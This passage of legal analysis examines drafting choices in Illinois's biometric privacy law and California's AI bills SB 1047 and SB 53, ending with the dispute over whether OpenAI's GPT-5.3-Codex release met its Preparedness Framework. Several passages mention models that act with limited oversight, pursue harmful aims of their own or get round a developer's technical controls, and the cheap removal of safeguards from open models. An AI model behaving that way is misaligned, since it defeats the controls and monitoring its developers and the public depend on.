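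In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that people can sue under the biometric privacy law without showing any injury beyond the violation of their rights under it. Chief Justice Karmeier noted that the state's consumer fraud law requires plaintiffs to show actual damage, while its AIDS confidentiality law requires only that they be "aggrieved", the word the legislature also used in the biometric law. He conceded that this comparison was not decisive, since a word can have different meanings in different laws. But the court had held in 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, and modern dictionaries define the word similarly. The court also reasoned that making people wait for a further injury would defeat the law's purpose of preventing irreversible harm.

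The decision is convincing, especially because no public official enforces the Act. If people could sue only after a thief had used their fingerprints, businesses would have had little reason to ask for consent. But the legislature could have avoided years of litigation by adding that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. *Rosenbach* also made the Act's remaining omissions more expensive, because once plaintiffs did not have to prove a loss, the size of a claim depended on how many violations their lawyers could count and how far back they could go.

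### How long do people have to sue?

Jorome Tims sued a former employer, Black Horse Carriers, for using workers' fingerprints to run its time clock. The Act sets no deadline for suing, so the courts had to borrow one from elsewhere in Illinois law. According to JD Supra, the candidates were a one-year limit for suits over "publication of matter violating the right of privacy" and a five-year limit for claims that have no deadline of their own. The appeals court applied both, giving people one year to sue over the sale or disclosure of their data and five years to sue over violations of the Act's other duties.

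In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court voted 5–0 to apply a five-year deadline to all claims under the law. It thought that two deadlines would create an "unclear, inconvenient, inconsistent, and potentially unworkable regime", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Ct.: 5-Year Statute of Limitations Applies to Biometric Privacy Claims*. Under the appeals court's approach, a worker whose employer scanned their finger and sent the result to a payroll company would have had one deadline to sue over the scan and another to sue over the disclosure. That approach did have some logic, because disclosing data resembles publishing it.

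### Is every scan a violation?

Two weeks later, the same court decided *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023). White Castle, a restaurant chain, had required its employee Cothron to scan a fingerprint to use the company's computer system. The company argued that any claim arose at the first scan and had expired long before Cothron sued. Cothron replied that a new claim arose with every scan. A federal appeals court asked the Illinois Supreme Court who was right.

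The law bars a business from collecting a fingerprint "unless it first" obtains consent, and White Castle argued that this wording refers to a single moment. It also argued that a business can "disclose" data to a given recipient only once. Four justices sided with Cothron, holding that "first" describes when the business must obtain consent and does not limit the duty to the first scan. The three dissenters argued that people lose control of their biometric data only once, when a business first collects it.

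The majority's reading of the grammar is better. A rule that nobody may enter a laboratory unless they first put on goggles applies to every visit. The dissent, however, describes the harm more accurately, because a company that already holds a worker's fingerprint learns almost nothing by scanning it again.

The case was formally about deadlines, but the answer also seemed to determine how much White Castle owed. The company estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion if Cothron represented as many as 9,500 current and former employees, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or fewer than 360 scans each at $5,000 a scan. One $5,000 award per employee would have cost $47.5 million.

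The majority thought judges could probably award less than $17 billion against White Castle, because the statute says a winner "may" recover damages. It found no sign that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses, and it "respectfully" suggested that the legislature make its intent clear. A company negotiating a settlement can't rely on judges' discretion, because nobody can predict how a judge will use it. The legislature had set damages at a fixed sum, which is a rule, but the court's answer made the total depend on a standard.

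### One firm's bill

Suppose a firm never obtained releases from its 100 employees, who each scan a fingerprint to clock in and out 250 days a year. Together they make 100 × 2 × 250 = 50,000 scans a year.

| How the court counts | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, one year | $50 million | $250 million |
| Every scan, five years | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
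| Every person, one year | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Every person, five years, same staff | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Over one year, damages are 500 times as large if violations are counted per scan rather than per person. The deadline for suing also matters much more under per-scan counting, because each extra year adds 50,000 violations. If the firm also sent every scan to a payroll company without consent, it would break the disclosure duty too, and every figure in the table would double.

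Counting scans is clear and easy because the time clock records them, but the count is a poor measure of harm. A firm that scans its workers twice a day does not do twice as much harm as one that scans them once a day.

### The 2024 amendment

The legislature amended the law at the court's invitation, and the change took effect on August 2, 2024. A business that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits "a single violation" of the duty to get consent, and the person can receive "at most, one recovery". The same applies when a business repeatedly discloses that identifier to the same recipient.

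Lawyers call this per-person counting, but one person can still have several claims. An employee whose fingerprint went to a payroll company and an insurer could seek an award for each disclosure. If an employer replaces its fingerprint reader with a face scanner, violations involving the scanner count separately. The amendment covers only the duties on consent and disclosure, so a lawyer could still argue that a business commits a new violation every day it fails to publish a retention policy.

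The legislature did not change the court's ruling on when claims arise, so a worker can still sue within five years of the latest scan. However, the worker cannot collect damages for every scan. This is sensible because it protects people who learn about the law late without multiplying what they are owed.

One drawback is that once a business has scanned someone unlawfully, further scans by the same method add nothing to the damages. A judge can order the business to stop, but only if somebody sues. A legislature could add a modest daily sum for businesses that keep scanning after a written complaint.

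The amendment also set no overall cap, so a company with millions of customers can still face a very large claim. In August 2026 a class action against Apple over iPhone face scans cleared an appeal. Young (2026) valued it at up to $32.5 billion in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That sum would pay $5,000 each to 6.5 million people.

### What about cases already in court?

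The legislature did not state whether the amendment applied to pending suits. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific Railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. If the railroad had acted intentionally, he could seek $7.5 million under the old text but only $5,000 under the new one.

Under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, while a change to procedures or remedies also applies to pending cases. At least three federal trial courts and several state courts treated the amendment as a change to rights and duties, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. When the question reached the federal appeals court in Chicago, Law360 reported, a judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change".

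In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (April 1, 2026), that court held that the amendment applies to pending cases. Chief Judge Brennan reasoned that the legislature had changed Section 20, which deals with remedies, but not the duties in Section 15. The plaintiffs argued that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation, so the amendment had turned thousands of violations into one. Brennan answered that *Cothron* decided only the question of when claims arise under Section 15, which does not use the word "violation."

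The question was closer than the opinion suggests. Brennan admitted that the *Cothron* majority had sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. The amendment also states that the business "has committed a single violation", which seems to describe the wrong and not just the payment. But the words "at most, one recovery" plainly concern payment, and *Cothron* had already suggested that nobody was guaranteed $1,000 for every scan.

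A federal court can only predict what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state judges do not have to follow its prediction. Lawyers still expected the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*. The ruling might also move some cases to state court, because federal courts usually hear an individual's claim under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Brennan warned the trial judges that they might have to reconsider their jurisdiction.

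### A checklist for liability clauses

The Illinois litigation suggests that a liability clause should state six things. The last column gives wording that would have avoided most of the disputes.

| What to state | The 2008 Act | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | "Any person aggrieved" | "A person whose biometric data a business collects, keeps or discloses in violation of this Act" |
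| What injury they must show | Not stated | "The person need not show any other harm" |
| What mental state the business must have | Negligence for $1,000, intent or recklessness for $5,000 | No change needed |
| What counts as one violation | Not stated | "All violations by one business involving the same person count as one violation" |
| The most a business can owe | Not stated | "A business owes no more than $50 million in total for one system, however many people sue" |
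| How long people have to sue | Not stated | "Within five years of the latest violation" |

The cap is the hardest item to get right. A sum that would ruin a restaurant chain might be trivial to Apple, so a legislature may prefer a percentage of revenue. The cap also has to apply to all suits about a system combined, or lawyers could avoid it by filing several. A legislature that later amends the clause should include a sentence stating whether the change applies to pending cases.

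The number of violations matters even when only the state can sue. California's SB 53 sets its maximum penalty per violation, as do some of the general laws behind the 2026 suits against AI companies. If a developer publishes a required safety document 100 days late, a court may have to decide whether that is one violation or 100. A legislature can choose either answer, but should write it into the statute.

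## California's SB 1047: reasonable care and a disputed public account

California's SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, left enforcement almost entirely to the state's Attorney General, whereas Illinois let people sue any business that mishandled their fingerprints. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Both houses passed it by large majorities in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The legislature rewrote most of the important phrases before passing it, so an accurate description of the bill from April could be out of date by August.

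The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to developers of "covered models". Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to check who was buying enough computation to train a covered model.

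### How "or" became "and"

As introduced, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "or a model that could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. In March the Legislature rewrote this as two separate tests, either of which was enough. By early June it had removed the performance test, and the bill required both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) incorrectly says that the bill started with a compute threshold alone, like the 10^26 operations that President Biden's 2023 executive order used as its working test for general-purpose models.

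Two hypothetical models from 2028 show what the change did. Model A uses better algorithms to match a large 2024 model with half the threshold amount of computation. Model B uses twice the threshold, but computing has become so cheap that training it costs $40 million.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (Biden's order) | Not covered | Covered |
| Compute or equivalent performance (February to May) | Covered | Covered |
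| Compute and a cost above $100 million (from June) | Not covered | Not covered |

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the "or" kept capable models covered as algorithms improved, while the "and" excluded models that became cheap to train as computing prices fell. In 2024 the $100 million condition made no practical difference, because 10^26 operations already cost more than that.

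The performance test was hard to apply. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what it meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that the definition lacked clarity, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Replacing the test with a $100 million cost threshold made the law clearer and easier to apply, but a worse fit for its intended targets. Under the final text, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold.

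### Certifying a model that does not exist yet

The February draft required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

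The Chamber's coalition said the bill created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer has to train a model to test it. This misreported the bill, which, as the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, only required developers to determine *whether* they could rule out the danger. Those that couldn't could still train the model if they took the listed precautions, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position.

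A milder version of the complaint was fair. Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, thought it impossible to account for a model's capabilities before training. The legislature softened the provision in stages. By March, a developer that made an honest mistake could avoid a violation if it promptly reported the mistake and stopped operating the model. In April the determination became optional and was renamed the "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it. The committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before the model exists.

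The perjury penalty remained until August because the bill still required developers to certify their compliance each year. The legislature then replaced that certificate with a signed statement and relied on civil liability for false statements.

### From assurance to care

Until August, the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

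Assurance depends on how confident one can be in the result, whereas care depends on what the developer did. A company that runs every test experts recommend and gets inconclusive results has probably taken reasonable care, but it can't offer much assurance. Brookings judged that the change from assurance to care probably made the bill less rigorous but more legally certain, since courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care.

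One clause in the final text did not rely on reasonable care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under a literal reading, a developer could take every reasonable precaution, misjudge the risk and still break that clause. A court might have read the clause together with the reasonable care provision and excused the developer, but the drafters could have made this explicit by adding "that the developer knew or should have known about".

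### What counted as a critical harm

The final bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would be committing certain crimes;
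- other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity".

The $500 million figure is a rule, but the bill left "mass casualties" undefined, and the last item is a standard.

The legislature also struggled to exclude harms that people could cause just as easily without AI. Early drafts counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee objected that this test might not cover stabbings by a robot, because the robot's creator could have stabbed people without it. The final text instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

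### Shutdown and modified copies

According to the Assembly committee, the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" was "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". Open-source developers release a model's weights so that anyone can download and change them, and they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

The February draft required the developer to be able to stop the model and all its copies on all devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", but it did not identify the person. If the drafters meant the developer, the duty was modest. If they meant anyone, no developer could both release a model's weights and obey the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis encouraged the second reading by describing a "kill switch" that worked "on all computers and storage devices".

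In June the Assembly committee redefined a shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the second phrase mentioned control, and courts often assume that such a difference is deliberate. But the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, which suggested that the limit applied to downloaded copies too. In August the legislature settled the question by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase.

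Modified copies raised a harder problem because, as Brookings notes, the May text let another company keep altering a model indefinitely without ever taking over responsibility for it. In June the committee made responsibility pass to whoever fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the original threshold, and the committee doubted whether a developer could keep a model safe through so much retraining. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the leaked total.

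The August amendments seem to have introduced a drafting error. To protect small companies, the legislature provided that fine-tuning would create a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million, and it put the same condition into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $500 to remove its safeguards as neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court could have fixed this by treating the copy as still being the original model, and the bill separately required developers to assess the risks of later modifications. But copies like this worried the bill's supporters most, so the definition should have clearly included them.

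### When the Attorney General could sue

Under the February draft, a court could issue an injunction "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The civil penalty clause had no such condition, so the state could seek a fine for a violation that had hurt nobody.

The final bill reversed this. Except where a developer silenced or punished employees who reported problems, the Attorney General could recover a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million if the computation cost $200 million. The clause on injunctions no longer required harm, so if a company trained a covered model without writing a protocol, the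 state could have asked a judge to order it to write one.

Supporters of the bill also misstated when the state could sue, making the bill sound milder than it was. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. In July, Wiener wrote that the state could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the bill at that time, an imminent risk was enough for an injunction, and the requirement of actual or imminent harm did not apply to civil penalties.

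### Four public claims

The best-known claim about SB 1047 was that developers could go to prison. The start-up investor Y Combinator wrote that they "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Senator Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) called this "categorically false" and added, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Wiener was right, because perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false, and a developer who only fails to foresee a misuse has not done that.

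Wiener also objected to a more careful sentence from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which said the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". That was accurate while the annual certificate carried the perjury penalty, though a fairer version would have mentioned that the crime was lying. The penalty did little for safety, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win, and it gave opponents a real criminal provision to cite in support of a false claim about prison.

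A second claim was that the bill regulated start-ups. The earlier text had no cost threshold, so it was reasonable to worry that the bill would cover start-ups once computing became cheap. After the bill gained a $100 million threshold in June, the claim was wrong about almost any company that would call itself a start-up. Brookings accuses a16z of misconstruing the bill by saying that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". But the June text did cover large-scale fine-tuning without any minimum cost, so a16z was wrong only if it meant that the bill covered fine-tuning at any scale. Wiener acknowledged the lack of a minimum in one passage of his July letter, but wrote elsewhere that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. The legislature added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning in August.

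Third, opponents said that the bill would end the release of open models. Fortune (2024) reported a16z's warning that it would "stifle open-source AI", and Y Combinator thought the shutdown and testing duties "could function as a de facto ban". No draft directly prohibited developers from releasing weights, so anyone who called the bill a legal ban misreported it. Whether the shutdown duty would amount to a ban in practice was open to dispute until August. Wiener replied that "kill switch" was "evocative but misleading" and that the June amendment had made the duty's limits "crystal clear". But the limits were still unclear after June, since the legislature would otherwise have had no reason to amend the definition again.

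The objection about open models was partly fair even under the final text. Brookings reports that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model could help cause mass casualties once its safeguards were gone, a jury might well find it unreasonable to publish the weights, and the bill would have stopped that release. Supporters could defend this result, but they could not truthfully say that the bill had no effect on open models.

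The last claim was that developers would be responsible for every misuse of their models. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) told legislators in June that before training began, developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The letter was describing an exemption that was optional by then, and the bill said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". This claim misreported the bill too, but the Assembly committee's analysis had also described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a fine-tuned model. Since committee staff made a similar slip, opponents may have made theirs honestly.

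In a letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats made the narrower objection that the original developer would be liable when someone else misused its model. The bill did allow that, but only for critical harms and only if the developer had failed in its own duties, and they mentioned neither limit. They predicted that big companies would therefore share fewer models with small ones. This was a fair objection because it concerned how companies would react to the law and did not depend on misreading it.

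### Two polls, two majorities

Most Californians probably learned about SB 1047 from summaries like these, and pollsters had to write their own. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, and Bold Decision, a polling firm, asked about the bill within weeks of each other. The table draws on AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

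| | AIPI, July 2024 | Bold Decision, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the bill | Safety tests, plus liability if a model causes catastrophic harm and its developer "did not take appropriate precautions" | A new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and possible fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" |
| Argument in favour | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
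| Argument against | Red tape, harm to innovation, companies leaving, and a burden on small and open-source developers | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |
| Neither | 22% | 26% |

Supporters led by 39 points in one poll and trailed by 18 in the other. Some of that difference may come from the samples or the dates, but the wording is the obvious explanation. Bold Decision misdescribed the bill in its question. Few small start-ups could spend $100 million on computation, and the bill's fines were for breaking its requirements, not for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". Bold Decision had also told respondents in the previous question that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

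AIPI's question was closer to the bill's text and included the opponents' case at some length. It still described the bill favourably, since few people oppose "appropriate precautions", and it left out the audits and the shutdown duty.

AIPI then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters were in favour. This poll is the best evidence of the three because each side could veto slanted wording. It suggests that most voters liked the idea when they heard a description both sides accepted. None of the polls measured whether voters understood the bill, or how many had an opinion before the pollster described it. The American Prospect reported that, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll that found more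 voters opposed than in favour.

### Reasonable care without a custom

The opponents' strongest argument was about "reasonable care", the phrase that survived in the bill. Jurors can judge whether a driver was careful because they know how people normally drive. In 2024 there was no normal way to train a frontier model carefully, because developers were still inventing their tests. The Chamber's coalition had warned senators in the spring that it was unclear what would count as "industry best practices". The Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that the bill would be hard to interpret because it used reasonableness in so many places.

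The final bill gave courts four factors to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Like the lists Diver described, this one gave the factors no weights. The comparison with similar developers was also a poor substitute for an industry custom. With only a handful of companies, all of them might be careless, or one unusually cautious company might make the rest look negligent. A jury would probably first consider these questions after a disaster, when the missing precaution would seem obvious.

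Supporters replied that developers already faced the same uncertainty. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", with no exception for AI. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. On this view, the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. Without the bill, a developer would face a jury under the same vague standard, but with no list of factors and no legally required protocol or audit to show that it had been careful.

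This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it is less convincing as a claim that the bill added little liability. In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff has to prove an injury and show that the developer's carelessness caused it. A court may blame the criminal who misused the model rather than its maker. SB 1047 would have let the state act before anyone was hurt, and it expressly included harms that a model "materially enabled". Wiener called its liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", which was true of who could sue and for which harms, but not of how early the state could act.

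The bill also partly addressed vagueness in a way that neither side emphasized, by requiring each protocol to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. If a company promised to test a model every month and skipped March, a court could identify the failure without deciding what reasonable care meant. In Kaplow's terms, developers would have drafted the rules, and the legislature would have supplied only the standard for judging them. The requirement would not have settled the difficult question of whether monthly testing was enough.

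### The veto

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's definition of a covered model. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards even to basic functions performed by large systems. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

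The governor's reasons did not depend on the false claims about prison. His first was that the bill's coverage did not fit the risk, and the drafting history strengthened that criticism. The "or" in the spring drafts would have covered some cheaper models that matched the largest ones, but the legislature had replaced it with a definition that covered only expensive models. Even the earlier version would probably have missed a small model built only for biology, so restoring it would not have fully met his objection.

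The second reason is weaker. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability whether its developer sells it as a hospital tool or a homework tool. Rules based on where a model is used would suit harms such as unfair hiring decisions better than the harms SB 1047 listed.

Wiener told Mission Local in 2026 that SB 1047 would have covered that summer's intrusion into Hugging Face. Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed Wiener's later bill, SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

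## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's controversial duty of reasonable care. The idea appears only in the Act's findings, which impose no duties, where the Legislature observes that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Under SB 53, the largest developers choose and publish their own safety measures, and can owe a penalty if they don't follow them. Other states' bills were also moving from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

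### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can check whether it meets both thresholds without guessing what a judge would consider reasonable.

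| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
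| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Owe a civil penalty for breaking these duties | No | Yes |

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up that lies about catastrophic risk from its frontier model violates the Act but owes no penalty under it. The Legislature may have wanted to spare small companies, but anyone who reads only the duties will think the start-up faces a fine.

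The Act deals with modified copies of models more neatly than SB 1047 did. It counts computation from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold, but a person or company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation. A start-up that spends $500 fine-tuning another company's open model therefore probably stays outside the law. The copy may still be dangerous, and the Act doesn't make anyone clearly responsible for it.

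### How a company's own document becomes law

A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using models inside the company. The Act doesn't prescribe a threshold or a safeguard for any of them.

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's framework binding by requiring the developer to "comply with" it as well as publish it. A developer that fails to do so can owe a penalty. If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release and then skips it, the company has broken California law, even though the legislature did not choose that test. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (Forlini (2026),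 in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Like SB 1047, the Act leaves companies, which know the most about their models, to write the detailed rules. The drawback is that each company decides how much to promise. A court can enforce "we will test every model monthly" but can enforce almost nothing in "we aim to test our models regularly." SB 1047 would have limited this problem by requiring protocols detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

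A company can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act doesn't require the company to publish the change before it takes effect. A company could arguably drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later.

The Act separately bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misunderstands its own framework may have a defence to a charge of misleading the public, but the Act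 gives it no such defence for failing to comply with the framework.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 also repeats an omission from Illinois's biometric law by not defining what counts as one violation.

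### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after the Act took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards the policy required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company was "confident" it had complied.

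The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row describes what could go wrong once a model reaches High capability and lists safeguards in the next column.

- The risk column warns that a model able to get round OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".
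- The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, meaning against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, "for large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't mention autonomy.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column on its own, so any model with High cybersecurity capability needs the protections before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI also applies the risk column's condition about long-range autonomy, so only a model with both capabilities needs them. As in *Duguid*, the autodialler case, the question is which parts of the text a qualifying phrase applies to.

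OpenAI's reading has some support in the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk described beside it. If that risk arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, a model that can't do so doesn't need the safeguard.

The Midas Project has the better reading. The safeguards column contains no exception, and another table in the same document lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI could make to show that it has adequate protection against a misaligned model. So the document treats a lack of autonomy as something to establish when assessing the safeguards, but OpenAI used it as a reason the requirement didn't apply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin isn't neutral, since the California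 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Encode among the bill's sponsors.

OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that safeguards were necessary regardless of a model's autonomy. It explained its intended meaning and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. OpenAI also said in the system card that its monitoring of internal models would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, that admission makes it hard for OpenAI to show that it had the required safeguards anyway.

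### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Under OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI told Fortune that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed. The company used proxies because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust test.

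The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security firm, tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. However, a US government testing centre found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the capability. A cautious company would have applied the cybersecurity approach to both, although the framework doesn't expressly require that.

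In a lawsuit, the Attorney General would normally have to prove the violation. Under OpenAI's reading, that would mean proving that the model had an ability nobody could reliably measure. Whether anyone could have enforced the promise therefore depends largely on which of the two readings applies.

### Who should bear the ambiguity?

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, partly because the state wrote the law and should have given fair warning. Both doctrines resolve ambiguity against whoever chose the words. Under SB 53 the developer writes the document it must follow, so it would have little basis for claiming that it had no warning of what the document required.

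The developer can also fix the problem most easily. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the table, while outsiders could only guess that it intended this condition. The Legislature instructed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. One of these is to inform the public, which a developer's private understanding of its published promise does not do.

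OpenAI can fairly answer that it wrote the disputed words in April 2025 as a voluntary policy, months before the Act passed. But it had three months between the governor's signature and the start of the Act's duties to revise them. A stronger objection is that resolving doubts against the developer would punish companies for being specific. If OpenAI lost this argument, lawyers would advise other developers to promise less. Reading frameworks strictly would therefore work best if the statute also required a minimum level of detail, which SB 53 does not.

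### Can a later clarification cure it?

If the Preparedness Framework always meant what OpenAI says it means, the note in the system card changed nothing and was unnecessary. If not, OpenAI was using the note to try to change a binding commitment, and it should have published a modified framework and a justification instead of just promising clearer wording in a future version.

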